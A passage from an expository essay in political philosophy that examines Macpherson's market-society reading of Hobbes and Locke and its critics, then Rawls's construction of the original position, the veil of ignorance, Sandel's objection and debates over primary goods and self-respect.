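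Hobbes can derive the war in chapter 13 from insecurity, though, as the example of the glory-seekers and the moderates showed. Nobody in that example hires anyone or sells anything, so the war does not require a possessive market society, and Macpherson's argument has to rest on the peaceful struggle in chapters 10 and 11. He maintained that Hobbes could not have convinced his readers by arguing from the state of nature without first showing how people must behave in society. Berlin questions this. A reader who already has a government mainly needs to know what would happen if it fell, and Hobbes can show him that with an argument from violence, whether or not he competes with his neighbours in a market.

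In *C. B. Macpherson's "Hobbes"* (1983), the political theorist D. J. C. Carmichael reads the text more closely, separating two claims and rejecting both. The logical claim is that a universal opposition of powers can be derived only from the market model. The textual claim is that Hobbes assumes such an opposition in chapters 10 and 11.

On the logical claim, Carmichael argues that several other assumptions would also produce the opposition of powers, and that they correspond roughly to Hobbes's three causes of quarrel: glory, distrust and competition. Hobbes places these causes in human nature, so they also operate in civil society, where the law limits the resulting conflicts. When the law fails, the conflicts become universal. Carmichael also suspects that Macpherson argues in a circle, using the opposition of powers as evidence that everyone's power is for sale, and then using the sale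 of power as evidence that everyone's power is opposed.

He goes further and says that the market model is inconsistent with universal opposition on the premises Macpherson prefers. The farm example gives some support for this. The tenant and the newcomer are rivals, but the tenant is not a rival of his two labourers in the same way, because he gains nothing unless they work for him. Macpherson himself thought that property owners would hold together as a class, and that Hobbes had overlooked this when he insisted on an all-powerful sovereign. Berlin objects that people who can trust one another enough to form a ruling class are no longer the people Hobbes described. If owners cooperate with one another and employers cooperate with workers, a possessive market society may be highly competitive without producing a struggle of each against all.

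The textual dispute is about two passages. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes speaks of the power of "one man" hindering that of "another", and Carmichael says that this need not mean every man against all others. Macpherson doubts this in his reply, *Leviathan Restored* (1983). He says that power as such is surely every man's power, and asks how Hobbes could define it as the excess of one man's power over another's unless he meant every man against all others. Macpherson's argument is the stronger one here, because Hobbes is giving a general definition, and it would be odd to define power by a feature that it has only sometimes.

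In the other passage, Hobbes calls a man's worth his price. Carmichael notes that Hobbes defines this price as what "would be given" for the use of the man's power, which does not mean that anyone sells it. Macpherson answers that things have prices only if people actually buy and sell them in a market. The historian Keith Thomas had suggested that Hobbes may have been writing about reputation rather than economic transactions. This reading is hard to reconcile with what Hobbes says next, that the buyer and not the seller determines the price.

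But Hobbes's examples are a general, whose price is high in wartime, and an honest judge, who is worth more in peace. Rulers hired generals long before most people worked for wages. The passage is good evidence that Hobbes thought about human worth in terms of buying and selling, but weak evidence that he pictured a society in which ordinary labour was a commodity.

In *Reply*, Carmichael (1983) observed that Macpherson now seemed to find the market society directly in what Hobbes says about valuing and honouring, instead of basing it on the opposition of powers. If so, Macpherson had given up the claim of logical necessity, which had made his charge more exact than Rousseau's.

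### The parallel charge against Locke

Locke's state of nature contains private property before any government exists, and Macpherson thinks it also contains a labour market. Isaac (1987), in *Was John Locke a Bourgeois Theorist?*, sets out the reasoning. God gave the earth to mankind in common, but each person owns his labour, and whatever he mixes it with becomes his. At first, he may take only what he can use before it spoils, he must leave "enough, and as good" for others, and he may claim only what he has worked on himself.

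On Macpherson's reading, Locke then removes the limits one at a time. Money does not rot, so a man who sells his surplus for gold can accumulate without waste. Enclosed land yields so much more than common land that even a landless day-labourer lives better than a king in America, which is supposed to make up for the land he can no longer claim. Locke removes the limit set by a man's own labour in one sentence, where he writes that the grass my horse has bitten, the turfs my servant has cut and the ore I have dug all become my property. The servant's cutting can make the turfs mine only if I already own his labour.

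Macpherson makes a bolder claim about rationality to explain why Locke describes the state of nature both as peaceful, since people in it can follow reason, and as full of fears and dangers. He says Locke had two pictures of human beings, one in which all are equally rational and another in which rational conduct consists in industrious accumulation, so that labourers who live from hand to mouth cannot be fully rational. Because full rights go with full rationality, only the owners become full members of political society, while the labourers are merely subject to its laws. Macpherson writes that a market society produces a class difference in rights and rationality, and that Locke "read it back into natural society".

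Berlin accepts much of the argument about property but rejects the argument about reason. Locke says that everyone except lunatics and idiots can know the law of nature. Macpherson cites, among other evidence, Locke's remark that people who work with plough and spade have no leisure for the "superfine distinctions of the Schools". Berlin objects that people can be unable to follow academic theology without being irrational. He also has a simpler explanation for the two pictures of nature. Christian writers had long described an original innocence that sin destroyed, and Locke may have repeated their account without reconciling its parts.

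Isaac also describes a different reading of the property argument, by the political philosopher James Tully. Tully reads Locke as a natural law theorist arguing against Robert Filmer, a defender of absolute monarchy. On this reading, Locke holds that because God made the earth and its people, human beings have only a conditional right to use the earth, for the preservation of everyone. Isaac thinks that Tully is right about Locke's intentions but that Locke's theory still justifies important features of capitalism.

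One part of Macpherson's charge is therefore better supported than the other. Locke does mention a servant, between a horse and a mine, and he doesn't argue that one person's work can belong to another. A reader from a society without masters and servants would have no reason to accept that it can, so this is a very clear case of over-inclusion. By contrast, Macpherson has to infer the difference in rationality from inconsistencies that have other plausible explanations.

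### What Hobbes had seen

Macpherson recognises that it is risky to attribute unstated assumptions to a dead author. Showing that an argument needs an assumption does not prove that the author made it, he says, because the author may have reasoned badly, or a different assumption might also complete the argument, so he sets further tests. If the author left the assumption out because his readers shared it, it should have been common at the time, and the author should mention or use it in another context. If the author was not fully aware of the assumption, it should make better sense of his argument, fit his experience of his own society and appear repeatedly in his incidental remarks.

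These tests are sensible, but the market is not the only candidate that can pass them. Berlin points out that people in Hobbes's world readily killed for principle. Assassins had murdered Henry III and Henry IV of France, William the Silent and the Duke of Buckingham, all powerful men. Anyone who had watched the religious wars could easily conclude that nobody is safe and that the weakest can kill the strongest. Hobbes had also read Thucydides, and the ancient sophist Thrasymachus had argued that the strong exploit the weak. Berlin asks whether Thrasymachus lived in a market society too. If he did, the term "market society" is too broad to be very useful.

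Macpherson believed that Hobbes's England came close to the possessive market model. Berlin thought it more likely that the new commercial order was still mixed with an older one of land and rank. He was not persuaded that laws restricting trade showed how strong the market had become, since medieval rulers had restricted trade too. Macpherson's position is more careful than this criticism implies. He says that the model does not require laissez-faire, under which the state leaves trade alone, and he admits that Hobbes's readers did not yet think and behave entirely as market men. A society can have a growing labour market alongside lords, guilds and royal monopolies.

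Still, a growing labour market shows at most that Hobbes could have drawn on one. The more mixed the society was, the less reason there is to suppose that he based his picture of human beings on its newest part. Tully (1993), in *After the Macpherson thesis*, compares the reception of Macpherson's book to that of Max Weber's thesis about Protestantism and capitalism. Macpherson's book began as a challenge to received opinion, became the orthodoxy, and then met criticism severe enough to make many scholars of the period sceptical. Some of its supporters now say that Macpherson was right for the wrong reasons.

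### Finding the missing premise

Macpherson's method does not depend on his history of Hobbes. A critic using it lists the premises that a theorist states and looks for a society in which all of them are true but the conclusion is false. If such a society is possible, the theorist has left out a premise. The critic then looks for an added premise that makes the conclusion follow, and asks which societies satisfy it. Macpherson stopped at a premise he thought strong enough, without checking carefully whether a weaker one would do.

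For Hobbes there are several additions of different strengths, and they support different conclusions.

| What the theorist adds | What follows | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Two people want the same scarce thing | They are rivals for that thing | Almost everywhere, at some time |
| Surprise attacks pay, and nobody can tell who will attack | Contented people may strike first | Where strangers meet without reliable protection |
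| Land is scarce and goes to the highest bidder | Contented people must earn more to keep their place | Where custom no longer protects tenants |
| Landless people also sell their labour | Ambitious people can bid more, and owners and workers become separate classes | Possessive market societies |

Berlin's caves belong in the first row. The second row is enough for Hobbes's war, the third may be enough for a lawful competition that contented people cannot avoid, and Macpherson's conclusion requires the fourth. None of these additions follows from the picture of people as self-steering machines. The first addition holds so widely that a theorist could defend it as an essential feature of human life, but additions that contribute more to the argument hold in fewer societies.

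This result does not depend on where Hobbes got his ideas. Even if he took them all from Thucydides, the tenant whose rent and tenancy custom fixes would still have no lawful rival to fear, so the claim that everyone must always seek more power would still be false of that tenant. And if Hobbes had copied his natural man from the merchants of London, the description might happen to be true of everyone. Finding the source of a premise may give a reader grounds for suspicion, but showing that the premise is contingent requires a society in which it fails.

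Lindsay defends Macpherson on similar lines. He says that even if early liberal thinkers did not draw their picture of human nature from the market, no critic he knows of has denied that the picture is in their theories or that it helps to justify market relations. The first part is too strong, since Carmichael denies that *Leviathan* contains the central assumption, the universal opposition of powers. The claim about justification is more secure, because a theory in which people naturally own and sell their labour makes wage labour look like an exercise of freedom, whatever its author intended.

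Macpherson thought Hobbes's account of human beings was more nearly true of Hobbes's own time than critics allowed, and false only as a claim about everyone. He did not dismiss it as worthless or conclude that Hobbes should have known better. A theorist could accept this and address the argument to people who have to compete just to keep what they have. The theorist would then have to tell them whether to submit to a sovereign who keeps the competition peaceful or change the rules of land and labour that force them to compete, a question Hobbes never had to face.

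## How Rawls builds the original position

Hobbes derived his state of nature from claims about human beings in general, so his critics could ask whether those claims were true only of seventeenth-century Englishmen. Rawls does not claim that the parties in his starting position resemble any real people. In *A Theory of Justice*, he treats the starting position as a set of choices that a theorist makes and has to defend. He lists twelve of these choices, gives the main variants of each, and marks the variants that together make up the original position.

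| Element | Rawls's choice | Variants he sets aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nature of the parties | Continuing persons, such as heads of families | Single individuals; associations such as states or churches |
| 2. Subject of justice | The main institutions of a society | Rules of associations; law of nations |
| 3. Alternatives on offer | A list of known conceptions of justice | A general description of all the possibilities |
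| 4. Time of entry | Any time, for living persons | All actual persons at once; all possible persons at once |
| 5. Circumstances of justice | Moderate scarcity, following Hume | The same plus further extremes |
| 6. Formal conditions on principles | Generality, universality, publicity, ordering, finality | The same without publicity, for example |
| 7. Knowledge | Veil of ignorance | Full information; partial knowledge |
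| 8. Motivation | Mutual disinterest | Some solidarity and good will; perfect altruism |
| 9. Rationality | Effective means to ends, with an objective reading of probability | Treating outcomes as equally likely when nothing favours one over another |
| 10. Agreement | Unanimous and permanent | By majority, for a limited period |
| 11. Compliance | Strict | Partial, in various degrees |
| 12. If the parties fail to agree | General egoism, in which everyone does as he pleases | The state of nature |

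These variants alone allow 31,104 combinations, though many would make little sense. Rawls conjectures that every traditional conception of justice has some starting position in which the parties would choose it. Some descriptions of the starting position, for instance, lead to utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce the greatest total or average satisfaction. Deriving a principle from some starting position therefore proves very little, so Rawls has to show that his own choice in each row is the most reasonable.

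### Scarcity, envy and the ban on proper names

The fifth element is a set of conditions that Rawls borrows from David Hume. Many people share a territory, nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest, and resources are scarce enough to cause disputes but not so scarce that cooperation breaks down. People also have different plans of life, limited knowledge and biased judgment. Rawls thinks that without such conditions there would be no occasion for justice. A community of saints who all worked selflessly for one clearly defined religious ideal, for example, could settle every dispute by referring to that ideal.

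Hobbes used similar premises to conclude that there would be war, but he also needed either a desire for glory or large gains from attack. Rawls leaves glory out. His parties want as high a score as possible for themselves and do not care how it compares with anyone else's. They feel no envy, so none of them would accept a loss just to bring others down. Rawls knows that real people envy one another, so he divides his argument in two. He first derives principles for parties without envy, then asks whether a society governed by those principles would provoke so much envy that it could not last. This is a reasonable way to use a false assumption, because he checks afterwards whether its falsity undermines the principles.

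The sixth element limits the principles that the parties may consider. A principle must be general, so it may not contain proper names, as "everyone must serve Pericles" does. It must also put conflicting claims in order, which "everyone may do as he likes" does not do because it leaves disputes to force and cunning. Finally, it must apply to everyone, be known to everyone, and be the highest standard to which anyone can appeal. Rawls admits that these five conditions exclude none of the traditional theories of justice. A starting position with only these conditions would be a clear case of under-inclusion.

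### Why Rawls gives up the state of nature

In a state of nature, the parties can use whatever advantages they have. Rawls illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who in 1955 applied game theory to two musicians who must divide their playing time. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke the piano. Matthew would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke prefers silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, which would hurt Luke more than it hurts him. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

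Rawls then makes Matthew a jazz drummer and Luke a violinist. If Matthew does not care whether Luke plays his sonatas, the same analysis gives Matthew as many evenings as he likes. Rawls rejects this result because the bargaining does not begin from a morally acceptable situation. He refuses to count "to each according to his threat advantage" as a conception of justice. Braithwaite's musicians are rational, and neither of them lies or breaks a promise. The unfairness comes entirely from what they know about themselves and each other, so Rawls changes what the parties know.

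Rawls has a second reason for giving up the state of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that people develop reason, morality and even language only as members of some society. He therefore sees no sense in asking how much of a person's income exceeds what that person would have had in a state of nature. He agrees with Rousseau against Hobbes here, but unlike Rousseau he does not try to describe what humans were like before society. Robert Nozick kept the state of nature because he held that individuals have moral rights, including property rights, that do not depend on social cooperation. Anyone who agrees with Nozick will think that Rawls wrongly leaves these rights out of the original position.

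### What the veil hides and what it leaves

The veil of ignorance hides more than the parties' wealth and talents. They also don't know whether they are cautious or optimistic by temperament, how rich or advanced their society is, or which generation they belong to. Rawls hides the facts about their society and generation because questions of justice also arise between generations, such as how much to save and how far to conserve natural resources.

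The parties know that the circumstances of justice hold, and they know every general fact that affects the choice of principles, including economic theory and the laws of human psychology. Rawls allows this because a principle is no use if people could not learn to live by it. If psychology shows that people raised under a principle would never come to care about it, the parties should count that against it.

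This could let contingent features in. Hobbes and Rousseau disagreed about the laws of human psychology, and parties who believed Hobbes would probably give much more weight to keeping order than parties who believed Rousseau. In practice the theorist takes the general facts from the science of his own time. Rawls reduces the risk a little by saying that, other things equal, a conception of justice is better if it depends on simpler general facts, because citizens should be able to see the grounds for it themselves.

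Since the parties all reason alike, Rawls says that we can view their agreement as the choice of one person picked at random. Nobody can hold out for better terms, because nobody knows which terms would be better for him. The parties can therefore easily reach a unanimous agreement, which fully informed people could do only in a few obvious cases. Rawls says that without the veil we could define justice as whatever people would agree to, but could say hardly anything about what that would be.

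He also says that he wants to define the original position "so that we get the desired solution". In context, he mostly means that the agreement should not reflect luck or threats, though the remark sounds like an admission that he rigged the result. The remark also fits how he settles the whole description of the original position, and there the charge of rigging is harder to dismiss.

### Working from both ends

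Rawls first describes the starting position using weak, widely shared conditions. If these do not yield a significant set of principles, he adds equally reasonable premises. He then compares the principles with considered judgments, which are moral convictions that people have examined carefully and hold with confidence, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. If the principles conflict with such a judgment, he can change either the description of the starting position or the judgment. He goes back and forth until the principles and judgments fit, and calls the result reflective equilibrium. He does not expect it to be permanent, since a new case or a new doubt about the conditions can upset it.

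Rawls faces both sides of the dilemma when he chooses the conditions of the original position. He keeps them weak and shared to avoid over-inclusion, and checks that they yield some result to avoid under-inclusion. If they don't, he adds premises, each of which risks over-inclusion.

Rawls does not show every step in building the original position, but he comes close in his treatment of saving. The parties do not know which generation they belong to, but they know they all belong to the same one. They could therefore agree to save nothing for their successors, since their decision cannot change whether earlier generations saved. Rawls finds this result unacceptable, so he adds to his description of the original position. The parties may, for instance, be heads of families who want their nearer descendants to do well, and they must choose a principle that they would want all earlier generations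 to have followed.

Rawls could have given the parties a duty to their descendants, but he wants to derive duties of justice from other conditions. Still, he made the addition because his first description led to the wrong answer, and its two parts are not equally safe to assume. Wanting earlier generations to have followed the same principle is close to ordinary fairness. A desire to benefit one's own descendants is common, but some people have no children, and those who do vary in how much they would give up for their great-grandchildren.

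If a theorist may adjust the description of the original position until it gives the right answers, it is hard to see what the contract adds to checking principles directly against our judgments. Sandel notes that Rawls seems to rely on both the social contract and reflective equilibrium to justify his principles, and that it is difficult to tell what role each plays. Rawls's answer is that we are confident about religious intolerance but much less so about the distribution of wealth. We can then use a description that fits our confident judgments to guide us where we are unsure, much as a scientist fits a curve to known measurements and uses it to estimate an unknown one.

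But many descriptions of the original position fit the same settled judgments. Descriptions that all rule out intolerance may still lead to different conclusions about wealth, and Rawls's later assessment suggests that these judgments give the least guidance where it is most needed. In a preface written in 1990, he says that the case for equal basic liberties is much stronger than the case for the difference principle, which requires economic inequalities to benefit the worst off as much as possible. He calls this second case "less evident" and doubts that it will ever have the same force.

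The judgments may themselves be contingent. Suppose one community is certain that religious intolerance is unjust, and another is equally certain that tolerating blasphemy is unjust. Both accept that nobody should tailor principles to his own case. The first community concludes that the parties should not know their religion. The second replies that the true religion is not a private circumstance like wealth, and lets the parties know it. Each community's description of the original position leads back to the judgment it began with, so both can reach reflective equilibrium. Rawls could say that the second community would change its mind on further reflection, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it would.

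### Disinterest with ignorance, or benevolence with knowledge

Rawls places the parties behind a veil of ignorance and assumes they are mutually disinterested, though moral choice seems to call for parties who care about one another. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, by contrast, held that the right action is the one that best advances the aims people would agree on if they knew all the circumstances and felt a benevolent concern for one another's interests.

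Suppose a strong farmer and a weak one must choose between two rules. If each keeps what he grows, the strong farmer gets 10 units of well-being and the weak one gets 2. If they pool part of the harvest, they get 8 and 7. In Perry's version, both know who they are, and each counts the other's well-being at some fraction w of his own. The weak farmer prefers pooling for any such w. The strong farmer compares 10 + 2w with 8 + 7w, so he prefers pooling only if w is above 0.4. The two therefore agree on pooling if he cares half as much about his neighbour as about himself, but not if he cares only a fifth as much.

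The idea of good will does not fix the value of w, which is why Rawls doubts that benevolent parties would reach a definite choice. With a hundred people there are 9,900 such values, one for each person's concern for each other person, and the theorist also has to work out how every rule would affect each person. Rawls thinks the result is too complex to yield any definite theory.

In Rawls's version, neither farmer cares about the other, but neither knows which of the two he is. Pooling gives a farmer 8 or 7, and keeping gives him 10 or 2. Pooling has the better worst outcome and the better average, 7.5 against 6, so both farmers choose it. Each has to consider the weak farmer's life because it may turn out to be his own. Rawls says disinterest and ignorance together achieve "much the same purpose as benevolence", with less complication.

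They are simpler, but not as simple as this example suggests. If better seed raises the strong farmer's result from 10 to 16 when each keeps his own crop, keeping has the higher average, 9 against 7.5, but pooling still has the better worst outcome. A party now needs some attitude to risk to choose between them, and behind the veil he doesn't know his own. Rawls argues for maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. He therefore has to say how much people should fear ending up worst off, though he no longer has to say how much they care about each other.

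The complexity objection also fails against perfect altruists, whom Rawls lists as a separate variant. If w is 1, both farmers prefer the rule with the larger total, so they always agree. To exclude perfect altruism, Rawls needs his other argument, that a theory of justice should not presuppose "extensive ties of natural sentiment". On this view, mutual disinterest is the weaker assumption.

The assumption of disinterest is weaker in one respect, because principles that disinterested parties would accept do not rely on anyone's kindness and so should still work among people who have little of it. But it is still an assumption about sympathy, since the theorist tells the parties to choose as if they had none. A theorist who assumed nothing would leave open how much they care about each other, and would face Perry's unknown numbers again. Rawls also departs from pure disinterest when he makes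 the parties heads of families. He then has to say how strongly they care about their descendants, which is a smaller version of his own question to Perry.

Some readers have concluded that the theory is egoistic, as Schopenhauer thought Kant's was. Rawls replies that they have looked at only one element of the description of the original position. The parties are mutually disinterested, but the citizens who will live under the principles need not be. They may love their families, serve their churches and make sacrifices for strangers. The parties are not selfish in the usual sense either, since the aims each turns out to have may include the good of other people.

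### Sandel's objection

Michael Sandel made the best-known criticism of this construction in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982). According to Rosen's *Liberalism, Republicanism and the Public Philosophy of American Democracy*, Rawls wants a deontological theory like Kant's, in which principles of justice do not depend on any particular view of the good life. Kant based his theory on a moral subject who stands outside the world of experience. Rawls uses the original position to keep the priority of justice without that metaphysics.

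Sandel thinks Rawls cannot both keep his principles independent of circumstance and avoid a disembodied subject. If the description of the parties draws on what people happen to want and the conditions they happen to live in, the principles depend on those circumstances and lose the priority Rawls claims for them. If the description leaves all of this out, Rawls "recreates in the original position the disembodied subject" that he meant to avoid. Such a subject has no basis for choosing, and its choice means little to people who do have families, histories and beliefs. This is very close to the dilemma of over-inclusion and under-inclusion, but Sandel applies it to the kind of self the theory needs as well as to the list of traits.

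Sandel calls this the unencumbered self. It stands apart from its aims and attachments and regards each as its own choice. His main evidence is Rawls's statement that the self is "prior to the ends which are affirmed by it". Sandel objects that many people do not experience their deepest commitments as choices. In later work he argues that American courts have failed some religious citizens by protecting religion as the product of free choice, when these citizens believe their faith binds them whether they choose it or not.

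Rosen replies that Sandel has read too much into one phrase. Rawls wrote it at the end of an argument against hedonism, where he denies that pleasure or any other single aim could settle all of a person's choices. He also says that people choose between future desires in light of the desires they already have. On this modest view, people can reconsider any of their aims, but never all of them at once with no existing desires to guide them. This describes most people fairly well, including many who would find it very painful to give up their religion.

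### A device of representation

In *Justice As Fairness* (1985), Rawls describes the original position as a device of representation and denies that it contains a theory of what people really are. He grants that obscure passages in his earlier book invite misunderstanding and that he has changed his views on some points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the veil of ignorance represents widely accepted constraints on the choice of principles. We can reason as the parties do without committing ourselves to a view of the self, just as we can play Monopoly without thinking that we are landlords.

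A reviewer in the Mises Review, who is no follower of Rawls, agrees with him here. Rawls asks how people with different conceptions of the good should divide the benefits of cooperation, and the reviewer points out that this question is separate from how easily people can detach themselves from their own projects. Han Shuifa (1997) is less satisfied in *桑德爾對羅爾斯《正義論》的批評*, a Chinese review of Sandel's book. Han reports that Rawls separates three points of view: those of the parties, the citizens of a just society, and you and me, who are assessing the theory. Rawls accuses his critics of mistaking the parties and the citizens, who are theoretical inventions, for real people. Han replies that this does not address Sandel's objection, which concerns the theory's concepts rather than its psychology.

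The reply refutes the charge that Rawls thinks people are really like his parties. Sandel also came to think that Rawls had freed his theory from disputes about the nature of the self, but only by exposing it to other objections. One is that a device of representation is only as sound as the convictions it represents. A rich man can see that his wealth gives other people no reason to accept rules that favour the rich. Rawls treats people's values the same way, but a religious believer does not see her faith as luck, like inherited money. She holds it because she thinks it true, and she may think its truth highly relevant to how people should live together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions critics who say that the original position omits relevant reasons, including the parties' knowledge of their final ends.

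Rawls could tell a woman who is certain of her faith that her neighbours are just as certain of other faiths, and that she would not want to be governed by their beliefs. This is a good argument for toleration, but she would hear it knowing what she believes, and she would have to accept it before she had any reason to step behind the veil of ignorance.

The reply also leaves one substantial trait in the description of the parties. In the revised edition of his book, Rawls says that they regard themselves as free persons who can change their final ends and who give first priority to preserving their liberty to do so. He uses this trait to explain why they would choose his principles over utilitarianism and rank basic liberties above economic gain, so his derivation of the principles depends on it. Even if the parties are artificial, the trait can justify anything to actual people only if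 they accept it as a view of themselves. A man who finds it unthinkable to leave his religion might prefer a state that protects the faith to one that protects his freedom to abandon it.

Rawls later says that citizens need to see themselves in this way only when they discuss political justice, and he limits his claim to democratic societies. He points out that a citizen who converts to another religion keeps the same property and basic rights. He adds that in many past societies basic rights depended on religious affiliation, so a convert could lose them. The ability to change one's religion may well be universal, but many societies have not treated it as something the law should protect. Rawls therefore has to defend that protection as morally right, since he cannot derive it from human nature.

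## What the parties want when they do not know their aims

The veil of ignorance stops the parties from favouring themselves, but it also removes most of the knowledge people normally use to make choices. A party who may turn out to be either a monk or a banker cannot tell whether to ask for monasteries or for low taxes. Rawls asks whether people in this position could do more than guess. They resemble the two farmers who were rational but had no ends, and so had no basis for preferring one division of the harvest to another.

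Rawls gives the parties wants that do not depend on any particular aim. They want primary goods, which he supposes a rational person wants whatever else that person wants: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. The parties assume that they would normally prefer more of these goods to less, so they can compare principles of justice by how much of each good they could expect under each principle.

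### Why more seems better than less

Suppose a party may turn out to be a hermit whose way of life costs 10 units of income a year, a teacher who needs 40, or an astronomer who needs 90 because of her instruments. An income of 40 is enough for the hermit and the teacher, while an income of 90 is enough for all three. A party who does not know which of the three she is will therefore prefer 90, even if she is not greedy. If she is the hermit, she has no use for the extra 80 units, but she loses nothing by having them.

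Rawls also uses primary goods to measure how well off people are. To find the worst-off group in a society, he compares how much of these goods people have, not how much satisfaction they get from them. He thinks people can agree on such a public measure but could not agree on who is happier, much less on whose way of life is worth more. The measure combines different goods into one index, so someone has to decide how much income a given amount of authority is worth. Rawls makes this easier by keeping the basic liberties equal for everyone and weighting the remaining goods only from the standpoint of the worst off. He admits that the weights still rest on intuitive estimates.

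If Rawls has left something important off the list, this second use makes the omission more serious. The parties will not seek the missing good when they choose principles, and nobody will count its loss afterwards. For example, when a new factory raises wages and empties a village, the index includes the higher wages but not the loss of the village.

### From chess to self-respect

The parties choose principles of justice partly on the basis of a list of primary goods, so Rawls would be arguing in a circle if he used those principles to draw up the list. He relies instead on what he calls the thin theory of the good, which is thin because it contains no principles of justice. On this theory, a person's good is the plan of life he would choose after careful thought about its consequences.

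This definition does not by itself specify what people want. Rawls imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and who earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems. If this is his nature and nothing can change it, then counting grass is his good.

Rawls therefore adds general facts about human beings. They have recurring needs, their abilities mature and require training, and they depend on one another. He leaves these facts to common sense and concentrates on a psychological law he calls the Aristotelian principle. Other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and they enjoy it more the more developed the ability or the more complex its use. For example, someone who can play both chess and checkers generally prefers chess.

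Rawls makes this more exact by arranging activities in chains, where each activity uses all the skills of the one before it and adds others. A person who starts a chain tends to move up it. The principle does not predict which chain he will start, and he stops when the strain of more training outweighs the enjoyment, or when he needs the time for something else. This is why people tie their shoes simply, although a prisoner with nothing else to do might develop an elaborate way of tying them. Rawls cites the play of children and animals as evidence for the principle, and suggests that natural selection must have favoured creatures that behave this way. He grants that it describes only a tendency, which can be outweighed by other factors such as fear of failure.

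The principle helps explain self-respect, which Rawls calls perhaps the most important primary good. A person with self-respect is convinced that his plan of life is worth carrying out and confident that he can carry it out. He is likely to find the plan dull if it makes no use of his abilities, and he cannot go on believing in it unless people he esteems appreciate what he does, which they tend to do when it shows skill. So each person needs at least one group whose members value his efforts. The group's absolute standard does not matter, and a village choir will do as well as an opera company. Without self-respect, Rawls says, nothing may seem worth doing, so the parties would accept almost any other loss to avoid the social conditions that undermine it.

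This supports some primary goods much better than others. People who like to develop their abilities have reason to want education, freedom of association and a choice of occupations. They have less reason to want ever more income. A chess player, for example, needs only a board and an opponent. Rawls himself names religious devotions among the activities that people keep elaborating almost without end, and monks have often elaborated theirs with very little money.

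Here he says that the thin theory and the general facts must be able to account for the list, but he declines to make the case because the claims of these goods "seem evident enough". A defender can still use the argument about the hermit and the astronomer, which gives a reason to want more income without relying on the Aristotelian principle. But that argument holds only if the party's income can rise while everything else her plan requires stays the same.

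### Plans that need other people

In 1973, Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz argued that the list of primary goods was not neutral between plans of life. According to Adrian Piper, in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Nagel objected that the idea of primary goods favours individualist conceptions of the good over those that depend on how people are related to one another. The parties may therefore commit themselves to social arrangements and find, once the veil is lifted, that these violate their deepest convictions. Schwartz, in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973), gave the example of a person who discovers that she is a socialist. As Piper reports the argument, because the parties prefer more wealth to less, they help to create a society built on that preference, which she would find unacceptable.

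The objection is clearest when the goods on the list compete with something not on it. Suppose the parties must choose between two sets of economic rules with the same basic liberties. Under the first, everyone earns 40 units and most people spend their lives near where they grew up. Under the second, everyone earns 70, but employers keep moving their workers from town to town. An art collector who needs 60 units to live as she wishes can do so only under the second. A man who wants to farm common land with lifelong neighbours needs only 20 units, but he needs the neighbours to stay, so he can live as he wishes only under the first. Parties who count income choose the second set of rules. The farmer can then give away his extra 50 units, but his neighbours will still have to move.

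Rawls could answer that the farmer is free to find others who share his ideal and settle somewhere with them. This is a good answer when a way of life needs only a few dozen willing people. It is weaker for Schwartz's socialist, who wants the whole economy to run on different motives. She can't get this by joining a like-minded group, and she can't reasonably expect the collector to agree to it. Any set of rules will make some ways of life harder than others, so no list of goods can be expected to serve every plan equally well. Nagel and Schwartz can accept this and still object to Rawls's claim that rational people want these goods whatever else they want. The farmer and the socialist may be perfectly rational people for whom a society that pursues more of these goods is worse.

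Piper points out that these critics all treat the parties as mature people who will later live in the society they have chosen, remember the agreement and regret it. But the parties are theoretical inventions, so nobody steps out from behind the veil to discover that she is a socialist. The substance of the objection remains, though, because an actual socialist can ask why she should care what parties who want more wealth than she does would choose.

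### Self-respect and belonging

Philip Pettit (1974), in *A Theory of Justice?*, argues more broadly that Rawls's theory is not universal. People in different cultures would not have equal reason to accept it, he says, because the parties have the outlook of people in Western democracies. Pettit notes that Rawls does not argue for his list, and suggests that this is because Rawls trusts psychology to supply laws that hold everywhere, and so sees no need to ask whether people in another society would attribute the same wants to the parties.

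Pettit also draws on Macpherson, who said that the individual in Locke's or Hobbes's state of nature was already a market man. To Pettit, the parties in the original position look like extreme cases of socially mobile individuals, since only someone used to moving between social positions would find it natural to imagine having none. He does not press this point, because a person from a less mobile society could logically follow the thought experiment too. He gives more weight to self-respect, the one primary good for which Rawls offers an argument.

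Rawls defines self-respect in terms of a person's own plan and his own ability to carry it out. Pettit objects that people in a more tightly knit society might think self-respect also requires seeing oneself as part of a larger group in which one believes. Rawls can accommodate much of this, since he already says that people need the esteem of their associates, and a person's plan of life may be to serve his clan. But a man might serve his clan well, and hear so from all his relatives, at a time when the clan has disgraced itself. By Rawls's definition his self-respect should be intact, since his plan still seems worthwhile to him and he is good at it, yet he may feel too ashamed to respect himself. The clan's standing would then be among the social bases of his self-respect, and a list of individual rights and incomes leaves it out.

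Rawls appeals to self-respect to show why the parties would give priority to equal liberty. In a just society, he says, people's self-esteem rests on the public recognition of their equal rights and not on their income. Pettit replies that an unfree society could still contain enough associations to give everyone a source of self-respect. He concedes that there may be little room for self-respect under a dictator who rules by terror. That supports freedom from arbitrary arrest, but it does not show that people also need the freedom to choose an occupation, which Rawls puts under the same heading.

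Rawls considers societies in which people draw self-respect from a fixed rank, such as feudal and caste societies. He says this works only while people believe that no human choice could alter the ranks, which the parties can't believe because they are choosing their institutions. Pettit answers, correctly, that people could also respect themselves in a fixed rank if they thought the system of ranks was the best one available. But Rawls can also appeal to the veil of ignorance. A party considering a caste system must allow that she might be born at the bottom of it, where she would have to bear everyone else's contempt. Some people who believe in the system may be able to bear this, but she does not know that she will be one of them.

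### Classes and incentives

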